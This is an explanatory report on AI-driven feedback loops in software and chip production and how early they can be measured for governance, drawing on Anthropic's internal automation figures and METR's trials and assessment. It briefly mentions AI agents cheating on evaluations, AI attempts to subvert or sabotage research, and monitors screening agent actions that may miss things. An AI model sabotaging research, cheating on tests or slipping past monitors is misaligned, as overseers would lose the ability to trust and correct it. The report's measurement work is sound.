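# Which feedback loops in AI production can be observed early enough to govern

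## The four loops and what "early enough" means

A feedback loop in AI production is a process in which better AI improves an input to AI development, and the improved input then yields better AI. The inputs are the labour of engineers and researchers, the algorithms they devise, the chips that run those algorithms, and the factories that make the chips. For example, a company closes a loop when its current model writes training code for its next model. A loop also closes when AI tools help lay out a processor and someone later trains a better AI on it.

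The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for this idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), before there was an AI industry. An ultraintelligent machine would surpass any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion".

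Good's explosion begins only once a machine beats people at everything, but today's loops began well before that point. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. By then, frontier AI companies were using their best models, often before releasing them to anyone else, to build better ones. Some participants saw this as the start of Good's explosion, while others saw a labour-saving tool like spreadsheets and modern programming languages. Participants found no easy way to settle the disagreement in advance, because each side had a ready explanation for any evidence against its view.

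### From three loops to four

The classic version of the argument concerns only software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) adds two loops that involve hardware.

In their software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and the enhancements that developers add to a model after its main training. The central example is a frontier laboratory where AI does all the research and engineering. In the chip technology loop, AI improves chips so that each one performs more computation. The central example is AI doing all the research and design work at firms such as NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print circuits onto silicon. The chip production loop increases the number of chips. In its full form, robots mine and transport the raw materials, and build and run the chip factories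 (fabs).

More or better chips improve AI even if the software doesn't change. They allow larger training runs and let a company run more copies of a model at once. If the model does research, running more copies is like hiring more researchers.

AI revenue can drive the chip production loop without robots, which makes the loop less remote than it sounds. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes the mechanism: AI earns revenue, the revenue pays for more chips, and the chips run more and better AI, which earns more revenue. By its estimates, frontier companies' computing power was growing three- or fourfold each year, and their revenue four- or fivefold. The term "fab investment loop" covers both AI paying for new fabs and AI helping to build them. "Chip design loop" is a plainer name for AI doing the research and design work that makes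 each chip better.

Davidson and colleagues call their choice of three loops "natural but somewhat arbitrary", and note that each can be divided further. For observing the software loop, an important division is between automated engineering and algorithmic efficiency. In automated engineering, AI systems write the code, run the experiments and manage the training of their successors. Algorithmic efficiency is what the work yields, measured by how little computation a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates the extent of automation from the rate of AI progress, and proposes fourteen metrics for the automation of AI research and development (R&D).

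An example shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose a research project takes people 100 days. AI then takes over 80 per cent of the work and does it ten times as fast, while people do the remaining 20 per cent at the old speed. The project now takes 28 days, eight for the AI's share and twenty for the people's, which is a speed-up of about 3.6. Even if the AI's share took no time at all, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up could not exceed five. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and participants at the Georgetown workshop discussed it as one of several models of automation.

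If the AI also does the last fifth of the work, again at ten times human speed, the project takes ten days. AI's share of the work rises only from 80 to 100 per cent, but the pace of research nearly triples. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the final bottleneck could speed up progress dramatically while barely moving the metrics.

Efficiency can also improve without AI doing the work, because people had a good idea, assembled better data, or trained at a larger scale. An efficiency figure does not separate these causes from one another or from the work of AI. Evidence of a software loop therefore has to show that AI is doing the work, that the work is yielding more than before, and that AI's involvement explains the increase.

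### How long each loop takes

Every loop takes time to complete. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a new leading model takes about three months. This is the main delay in the software loop. Enhancements made after training take much less time.

Chips are slower. A fab can begin printing a new design within weeks, but a few new chips change little, so the relevant delay is the time needed to print a stock as large as the existing one. Davidson and colleagues estimate this using NVIDIA's AI chip revenue as a proxy. That revenue had been doubling about every twelve months, so replacing the stock would take roughly a year, or less if companies reserved a larger share of the new chips for frontier training. Building a new fab takes years.

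These figures are for typical cases, and delays vary widely within each loop. A new NVIDIA design can often go straight into an existing fab. An improvement to ASML's machines takes effect only after ASML has built the new machines and chipmakers have installed them, and basic research on materials can take far longer to reach a product. Davidson and colleagues also expect the delays to shrink as AI gets better at the tasks that cause them, so the estimates of three and twelve months may not hold.

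They expect AI to take over software work first, chip technology second and chip production last. Software development is entirely virtual. Laboratories can generate the data they need to automate it, they have direct access to their own workflows, and a company that wants fast progress has the most to gain from the loop with the shortest delay. Chip research is also virtual, at least its cognitive part, but much of the skill passes from master to apprentice inside firms that are not AI laboratories. Its tasks are also more varied, and testing an idea usually takes a physical experiment. Chip production needs advanced robotics, which has been one of the slower areas of AI to develop.

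Even if AI fully automated software and chip research on the same day, the software loop would advance faster, because it could complete several cycles before the first large batch of new chips arrived. But the financial half of the fab investment loop is already running, because it requires only customers who pay for AI, not automated chip work.

Whether each round of a loop comes faster than the last depends on returns to research, meaning how many times output doubles when research input doubles once. A loop can matter for governance even if its rounds don't get faster, because a single large jump in the pace of progress is enough to make institutions fall behind.

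### The test for "early enough"

Three lengths of time decide whether a warning is of any use. Detection lag is the time between a change and the first reliable evidence of it reaching someone who can act. Response time is the time that person or body needs to decide on a measure and make it take effect. The third is the window: the time from the change until the response would no longer work. An observation comes early enough if

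detection lag + response time < window.

Suppose a company reports on its use of AI every three months, and its pace of progress doubles the day after it finalizes a report. The next report comes three months later, outside experts need three more months to verify the figures, and a regulator needs another two to act on them. The detection lag is six months and the response time is two. In those eight months, the company makes as much progress as it would have made in sixteen months at the old pace. Each month cut from the delay reduces that total by two months.

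That assumes the pace doubles once and then holds steady. If it doubles again after four months, the same eight-month delay covers twenty-four months of progress at the old rate (four months at double speed, then four at quadruple speed).

The numbers in this example are invented but not far-fetched. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has suggested that companies publish their highest internal benchmark scores on a fixed calendar, for instance every three months, instead of mostly when they release a product, as they do now. Mogensen and Stockton summarise the proposal in *Beyond benchmarks*. As for verification, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15, sixteen weeks earlier, had already crossed the company's early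 warning threshold.

Two months for the response is probably optimistic, because it assumes that a regulator has a suitable measure ready and the legal power to impose it. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) begins from a letter of July 2026 in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. They were asking for a capacity that still has to be built, so the response time includes the time to build it.

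The window is the hardest of the three to estimate, and it depends on the response. A rule that people must review AI-written code works only while the company still employs people who understand the code. Chan and colleagues note that researchers who no longer do hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge needed to spot errors. Restricting chip sales works only until the buyer has the chips. Toner and colleagues suggest that AI that is good at AI research might still need much new data or trial and error before it could do much in other fields. In that case, there would be some time between heavy automation inside the companies and large effects outside them. If the skills transfer easily, that interval could be very short.

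An eight-month delay is long enough for the software loop to go round more than twice, with a new leading model every three months and smaller improvements in between. It is about two-thirds of the time that Davidson and colleagues allow for making a new stock of chips, and a small part of the time it takes to build a fab. A reporting system with this delay might therefore be fast enough for factories, even though it is far too slow for software.

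### Who sees the signs

Detection lag depends on who is looking, and there are four observers to keep apart: the laboratory, its suppliers, a state and the public.

The laboratory is closest to the software loop. Its staff know which internal models they are using, how much computation those models consume and how much of the engineering people still do. But the laboratory has to collect much of the relevant information deliberately. Chan and colleagues rate spending and headcount as fairly easy to compile from existing records, while counting defects in AI-generated work would require a system for labelling which work the AI did. Without one, a laboratory can know almost as little about those defects as an outsider.

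Suppliers are chip designers, fabs, the firms that equip fabs, and data centre operators. They learn of a new chip design or a large order long before anyone can use the product. They usually cannot tell whether the buyer will use the chips for research or to serve its own customers. There are many suppliers, in several countries; Davidson and colleagues list Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands alongside the United States. A software loop, by contrast, could in principle run entirely inside one American company.

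Governments see what companies volunteer and what the law requires them to disclose. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps as industry-wide totals, on matters such as AI's part in high-stakes decisions and incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research. Cotra is sceptical of leaving the evidence with an agency, because the useful indicators are still changing and interpreting them takes an open scientific discussion that a small, technically understaffed office could not replace. Cotra compares this arrangement to a pandemic in which only governments had the epidemiological data. There are also so few frontier companies that people could guess which figures in anonymous totals belong to which company.

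The public can see released models, published scores, financial filings and whatever researchers can piece together from sources such as LinkedIn profiles. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much this leaves out. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to internal information but, according to a notice in the report, redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep other developers from using it to speed up. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the support for them on trust.

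### What makes a good indicator

Indicators differ in how early they move, how specific they are to the change in question, and how hard they are to fake, and few do well on all three.

A leading indicator changes before the outcome it warns of. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored test tasks, can serve as leading indicators of automated engineering, because a model must be able to do a task before a company can hand it over. Records of how a company uses AI come later, as Toner and colleagues observe, but they describe real work, which benchmarks only approximate. Chan and colleagues concede that many of their metrics lag, and that the chance to intervene may have shrunk a good deal by the time those metrics look worrying.

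Many of the convenient measures are not specific enough. The share of research spending that goes on computing power instead of salaries is easy to calculate and should rise as AI replaces human labour, but it also rises when a company starts a bigger training run or when chips become more expensive. Cotra prefers to measure the fraction of changes to a company's internal code that AI has both mostly written and mostly reviewed. A rise in that fraction is harder to attribute to other causes, but only the company can measure it.

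Indicators can also be faked. A company that fears regulation has a reason to understate how much it has automated, while one courting investors may be tempted to overstate it. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent third parties corroborate the figures or collect them under standard rules. Physical things are harder to misreport than answers to a staff survey. A half-built fab is among the hardest indicators to hide, but it is a very late sign that demand for chips has grown.

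Good measurement does not determine when to act. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises this objection to Chan and colleagues' metrics, asking what value of a metric indicates too much risk. If nobody has agreed on an answer beforehand, the time spent debating it adds to the response time.

### Capability indexes

Measurements of both software loops use capability indexes, which combine many benchmarks into one score. These indexes exist because a single benchmark is useful only briefly. A new benchmark is so hard that all models fail it, and a year or two later the best models all get nearly everything right, so neither result shows which model is better.

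The remedy comes from school examiners, who have long needed to compare students who sat different papers. The best-known index of this type is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* traces the index to the statistical technique examiners developed for comparing those students. If some models have taken both an old benchmark and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is, which makes it possible to compare a model that took only the old one with a model that took only the new one.

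Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the underlying formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. With α at 2, a model one unit more capable would score 88 per cent, and a model one unit less capable would score 12 per cent. Ho and colleagues used a program to find the values of C, D and α that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

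The scale's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets them by assigning 130 to an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 150 to GPT-5. Differences between models' scores are still meaningful, and a change in the slope of the line over time indicates that progress has sped up or slowed down. On the original scale, Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The sixteen months of progress in the example above would be about one and a third times that difference.

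Ho and colleagues also tested whether an index could detect an acceleration. They simulated years of benchmark results in which the speed of progress suddenly doubled, then used a program to look for a bend in the trend line. The program detected the acceleration within two to three months when the data were moderately noisy and all models sped up together. Detection took much longer with noisier data. When the simulated data contained no acceleration, the program still reported one 38 per cent of the time on average. They conclude that such an alarm is good for prompting a closer look but should not be used alone.

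On real data, the same program found a bend in April 2024, after which the frontier rose 1.95 times as fast as before. This was below the cut-off of 2, so it would not have triggered an alarm. Even if it had, the bend would not have proved that there was a feedback loop. Ho and colleagues think the fast progress from late 2024 owed much to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and an index does not show whether people or AI systems came up with an improvement.

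Developers can also bias the scores by reporting only favorable results or by training with particular benchmarks in mind. Epoch AI counters selective reporting by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, but it acknowledges that training with benchmarks in mind can still inflate a model's score. A public index also cannot include a model that outsiders have never tested.

A laboratory can score its internal models before release. Anthropic uses its own version of the index, the AECI, which adds many internal benchmarks to Epoch AI's public data. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, the links between the internal and public results are too sparse to compare AECI scores directly with Epoch AI's.

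## Automated engineering: Anthropic's measurements of its own work

An automated engineering loop should be visible in the daily work of the people building the next model, earlier than in a capability index, which scores finished models. Anthropic has published an unusual number of figures about that work. Most come from three documents: the mid-2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, a September post with measures the company intends to keep publishing, and the October securities filing for its stock market listing. The figures count different things, and none directly measures how fast AI is improving.

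### Counting code

In May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase. The figure therefore excludes scripts that people ran once and discarded. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit and run code itself. Anthropic considers the 80 per cent figure conservative because its attribution system misses some of Claude's lines, and because the remainder includes code that ordinary programs generated rather than people.

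By September the share was over 90 per cent, according to the October filing. LeMagIT used the figure in its headline, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). This may not be a ten-point rise. Anthropic's leaders were already saying 90 per cent or more in the spring, but they were including scripts and experimental code. The share also has little room left to rise. A move from 90 to 99 per cent would look small on a chart, even though it would cut the share written by people by a factor of ten.

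Code per engineer has no such ceiling. Lines merged per engineer per day were flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, and reached eight times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026. The essay's introduction gives the baseline as 2021–2025, which would include the start of the climb. The figure is total code divided by the number of people who contributed any in the past twelve months. A few people running large numbers of agents could raise this average a lot, yet Anthropic attributes it to "the typical engineer".

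The filing put daily code per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level, Infobae reported in October 2026. If the filing and the essay use the same measure, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, after rising by about 40 per cent in the quarter before. But the measures may well differ, because the essay counts merged lines, while the filing counts code contributions, which could cover more. Drawing a trend line through 8 and 45 would be a mistake until Anthropic publishes the definition.

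Anthropic concedes that even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. The company also says it does not reward staff for lines of code, so they have one less reason to write more than they need.

### Polls and fixed tests

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams on how much they produced with Mythos Preview, then an internal model, compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which matters because some work would not have been done without AI. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Nobody was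 going to spend that long on it, so counting the four years as time saved would greatly overstate the benefit.

Anthropic expects the true figure in March was somewhat below four. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is much more sceptical. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he complains that Anthropic first published the result with almost no detail about the survey, and that "four times more productive" has several meanings. It could mean that AI is as useful as having every employee work four times faster at everything, including meetings, or as useful as having four times as many employees, which is worth much less. It could also mean that the particular tasks employees did last week would have taken four times as long without AI. Greenblatt's low-confidence guess for the first meaning was about 1.55.

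Fixed tests avoid this ambiguity. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The 52 times figure depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The test is still a sound way to compare models, and it is easy to repeat. But Claude is given the goal and the measure of success, and choosing those is a large part of research.

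A third exercise tried to measure that part. Anthropic found 129 moments in research sessions from January to March 2026 when a researcher took a detour that later proved unhelpful. It showed various models only the work up to each moment and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher made the better suggestion. Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent.

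Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the staff had chosen badly, so these percentages do not show that Claude has better research judgement than the staff. On a separate set of 127 moments when the person's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more useful, though each figure is based on 129 cases and has a margin of error of roughly eight points either way. The improvement is probably real, but this is weak evidence for how fast judgement is improving.

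### The 26 per cent

Anthropic's September post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, replaced these scattered results with three measurements: how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and where the computing power goes. The headline result from the first was that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work.

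The scale behind it comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, in which Anson Ho of Epoch AI proposed a new way to track research automation. (O\*NET is the US government's catalogue of occupations and the tasks they involve.) The scale has six levels, from 0, with no AI involvement, to 5, where AI works alone. In between, AI first assists, then collaborates, then leads. At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

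IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes how Anthropic applied the scale. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude rated it on the scale. In August, over 90 per cent of the work was at the "collaborates" level or higher, and none was at level 5.

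In February, Claude led under 1 per cent of the work. (KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, gives 1 per cent for March.) A rise from 1 to 26 per cent in half a year is startling, but some of the increase may come from the scale. A task counts only once it is rated "leads", so if many tasks were just below that level in spring and just above it in summer, the share would rise sharply even though the work changed much less. Publishing the share of tasks at every level each month would show whether this happened. It would also help if someone other than Claude graded a sample.

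For governance, when outsiders learn of an increase matters as much as its size. Anthropic published the August figure on September 17, a short delay by the standards of company reporting. But it published the winter figure in the same post, so outsiders learned of the increase only after it had been under way for about six months. Regular publication avoids that delay for future changes. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

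The other two measurements, of agent oversight and computing power, are harder to interpret. About 30,000 agents worked on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor screened each action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000. A low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses things. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 reach a human reviewer. Safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in one sample week in July. If work advanced safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work, so the 6 per cent figure is conservative.

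### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published eleven days before Anthropic's post, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but the company expected overall progress to speed up less than those measures. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* (2026) post, from November 18, tracks the use of agents relative to the cost of human labour, how researchers spend their time, lines of code changed, experiments, and an internal version of the ECI. The two companies now measure similar things but have not agreed on common definitions, so readers cannot compare their numbers to tell which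 has automated more.

Google's nearest equivalent is much cruder. Chan and colleagues cite a figure from its parent company, Alphabet, that AI generates 50 per cent of new code at Google. The figure covers all of Google, where much of the code has nothing to do with AI research, and does not separate out Google DeepMind, which builds the company's frontier models.

### From more code to faster progress

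Amdahl's law gives a first estimate of the overall speedup. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times faster, a project that took 100 hours now takes about 56, a speedup of about 1.8 times.

That is sensible, but it doesn't fit what Anthropic observed. If each project needed the same amount of code as before, people working 1.8 times faster would write 1.8 times as much code, but Anthropic's people wrote eight times as much. So either they now put far more code into each project (extra experiments, tests, tools), or a lot of the new code is unnecessary.

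Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, takes the first possibility seriously in an analysis that some METR colleagues dispute. Kwa treats research as the product of two ingredients, code and everything else, and asks how much more research results when code rises eightfold and the rest stays the same. The simplest formula that economists use for such questions gives

researcher speed-up = M^β

M is the multiple by which code output has grown, and β is the share of time that coding took before AI. With M at 8 and β at one half, the result is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa's β is a guess, roughly the median of the answers people gave.

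The formula also assumes a value for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of thinking. At 0, more of one is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes. The higher the number, the more easily one replaces the other. Nobody knows the right value for AI research, but by a mathematical coincidence the choice hardly affects the estimate when code output has grown about sevenfold or eightfold. Raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 2 moves the estimate only from 2.75 to 2.91.

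The quality of the code matters far more. If AI mostly speeds up low-stakes code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, a rough estimate from METR's earlier data, the speed-up falls to around 2. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and Kwa thinks a value above 2 is likely. Kwa notes that these figures assume AI gives no help outside coding. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, gives the objections more weight. If the code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, real output has grown only about 2.7-fold, which is a speed-up of 1.6 by Kwa's formula.

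The method does not work with the filing's figure of 45. Replacing 8 with 45 in the same equations gives a speed-up of 3.7 when the elasticity is 0.5 and 12 when it is 2, so the fortunate coincidence no longer holds. Coding would also have to be at least 23 times faster per hour throughout that range, which is about the most that Kwa thought reasonable for the second quarter. It seems more likely that lines of code have stopped tracking useful work.

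Faster researchers still do not speed up AI progress in proportion, because experiments need computing power as well as people. Greenblatt's conversion has two steps. The first combines the two inputs:

pace of research = (labour speed)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

With computing power unchanged, researchers who work four times faster speed up research about 2.15 times. Greenblatt estimates that a third of progress comes from larger training runs instead of better algorithms, and the second step leaves that third at its original speed. Overall progress is then about 1.75 times faster (two-thirds of 2.15, plus one-third). The same two steps give the following results for the other estimates.

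| Starting point | Researcher speed-up | Speed-up of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's own guess | 1.55 | 1.2 |
| Half the job, eight times faster | 1.8 | 1.25 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's staff poll | 4 | 1.75 |
| Needed to double progress | 5.3 | 2 |

The exponents are also guesses. Greenblatt finds 0.3 or 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible, and with those values the staff poll's fourfold gain implies progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast. Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling of the pace of progress as a trigger. In the spring, the company estimated that reaching it would take an uplift of around 40 times, about ten times what it was seeing. Greenblatt thinks an uplift that large would much more than double the pace. People could therefore agree on how much faster the staff work and still disagree about whether the company was near the trigger.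 According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the inside assessment that METR published in November put Anthropic's pace at about twice the earlier one, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

### METR's trials

All of these estimates compare work with AI to an imagined version of the same work without it. In a randomised trial, researchers can measure work done both with and without AI. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, and the developers recorded how long it took. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (the confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 per cent), although the developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

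The slowdown finding is out of date, because it concerns the tools of early 2025 and people who were often new to them. The mistaken belief still matters when reading a staff poll, because skilled people judging their own work on code they knew well thought they were working faster when they were working slower.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the returning developers 18 per cent less time with AI, and the newcomers 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the data only very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up, and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger because the people and tasks that benefited most were missing from the trial.

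Some developers would not take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation too. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. Timing also became unreliable because people worked on other things while an agent ran.

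The trial became harder to run because developers had come to depend on the tools. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, tasks that developers do not choose, and assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. The last option solves the problem of withheld tasks but makes recruitment even harder. A trial inside a frontier company faces another obstacle, because few managers would let half their staff work without AI for a month to get a more accurate measurement.

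### Where the time horizon runs out

METR's other well-known measure, the time horizon, tests AI agents' performance on set tasks, not developers' habits. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to do over a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. METR then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve of its success rate against the human time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works. The professionals who were timed are more like new hires than experts on the project.

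The horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. The estimated growth rate depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The models had not changed, but the estimated growth over a year rose from tenfold to seventeenfold.

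The measure reached its ceiling in May 2026. METR estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. There are too few long tasks to show at what length the model's success rate falls to 50 per cent. New ones are expensive because they require paying professionals to spend days on each, and if horizons kept growing at the earlier pace, a task set with twice the range would be enough for only about three months. In METR's update of November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the rest of the title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

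Speed is a smaller problem. METR takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, partly because people have to check for runs in which the agent cheated. METR also doesn't evaluate every model, and it publishes results only once a model is public, so outsiders get no warning about internal models from the horizon.

### Fourteen metrics

Chan and colleagues meant companies to use their fourteen metrics together because no single one would be enough. The table lists all fourteen. The costs are based on their feasibility ratings. They describe only the first two metrics as leading indicators of automation. The other timing entries are inferred from what each metric counts, and the last column is based on the weaknesses they list.

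| Metric | Timing | Cost to collect | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI scores on research tasks | Leads | Low | Publish only the good scores, or train on the tasks |
| 2. AI, people and mixed teams compared | Leads | Moderate | Pick tasks or human opponents that suit the result |
| 3. Catching AI told to sabotage research | Leads incidents | Moderate to high | Try only easy sabotage |
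| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | Leads incidents | Low | Train on the tests |
| 5. Computing power needed for a fixed score | Lags | Low to moderate | Choose flattering benchmarks |
| 6. Staff surveys | Moves with use | Low | Word the question loosely |
| 7. AI's part in major decisions | Moves with use | Moderate to high | Understate what AI contributed |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | Moves with use | Moderate | Relabel activities |
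| 9. Defects in AI-generated work | Lags | Moderate to high | Define defects narrowly |
| 10. Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Lags | Moderate to high | Look less hard |
| 11. Number and performance of researchers | Lags | Low to moderate | Reclassify staff |
| 12. How research uses computing power | Moves with use | Low to moderate | Book research as product use |
| 13. Computing as a share of research spending | Lags | Low | Shift costs between budgets |
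| 14. What AI may do without approval | Can lead use | Low to moderate | Write rules that differ from practice |

The leading metrics are mostly easy to collect, but they show that automation is getting closer without showing how close it is. A collapse in headcount is hard to misread, but it might come late. People become more valuable as long as they do the part that AI can't, so a company might keep hiring until engineering is almost fully automated. Metrics 9 and 10 can improve just because a company checks less and therefore finds fewer defects and incidents.

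Lines of code, Anthropic's most quoted figure, are not among the fourteen metrics. The closest is the number of code changes, which Chan and colleagues mention only as a possible stand-in for a researcher's performance. Metric 8 would do more to settle the argument about those lines. By Kwa's equations, people would now spend 17 per cent of the day on code if code is a poor substitute for the rest of research, half if the two trade off evenly, and 83 per cent if it is a good substitute. Anthropic could find out which is closest from a few weeks of time records.

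## Automated engineering: METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

To find out whether Anthropic's models are improving faster than before, someone has to compare the scores of successive models, including those that only employees can use. Records of how staff spend their time would not show this. Anthropic invited METR to make the comparison in 2026. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story (Chan and Huamani, 2026), notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. While METR was at work, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down.

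The work ran from August 12 to October 29, and METR published its assessment on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a detailed news summary, METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

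METR saw far more than Anthropic publishes. Its own list, which Mowshowitz quotes, includes metrics from pretraining (the long first stage, when a model learns from a huge body of text) and reinforcement learning (a later stage, when it learns by trial and error on tasks). METR also saw the amount of computing power used in training, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding it up, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that this access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests.

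METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records and on conversations with staff. Rerunning a handful of benchmarks on an internal model would have been a fairly easy way to check the scores.

### The estimate and its margins

Most of the METR team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. Making a program run faster qualifies, but deciding which research question deserves a year of work does not.

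Most of the published support comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index. METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

Even the bottom of that interval is a substantial acceleration, but the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. As Brinsa points out, it leaves out the choice of which models to include. It also leaves out the assumptions behind the index, including how many of the benchmark tasks are very hard. Turning the share of tasks a model solved into a level of capability requires that assumption. A rise from 90 to 95 per cent is a big step if a few tasks are far harder than the rest, but a small one if they are all about equally hard. Under different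 assumptions of this kind, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later climb look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 could be too low.

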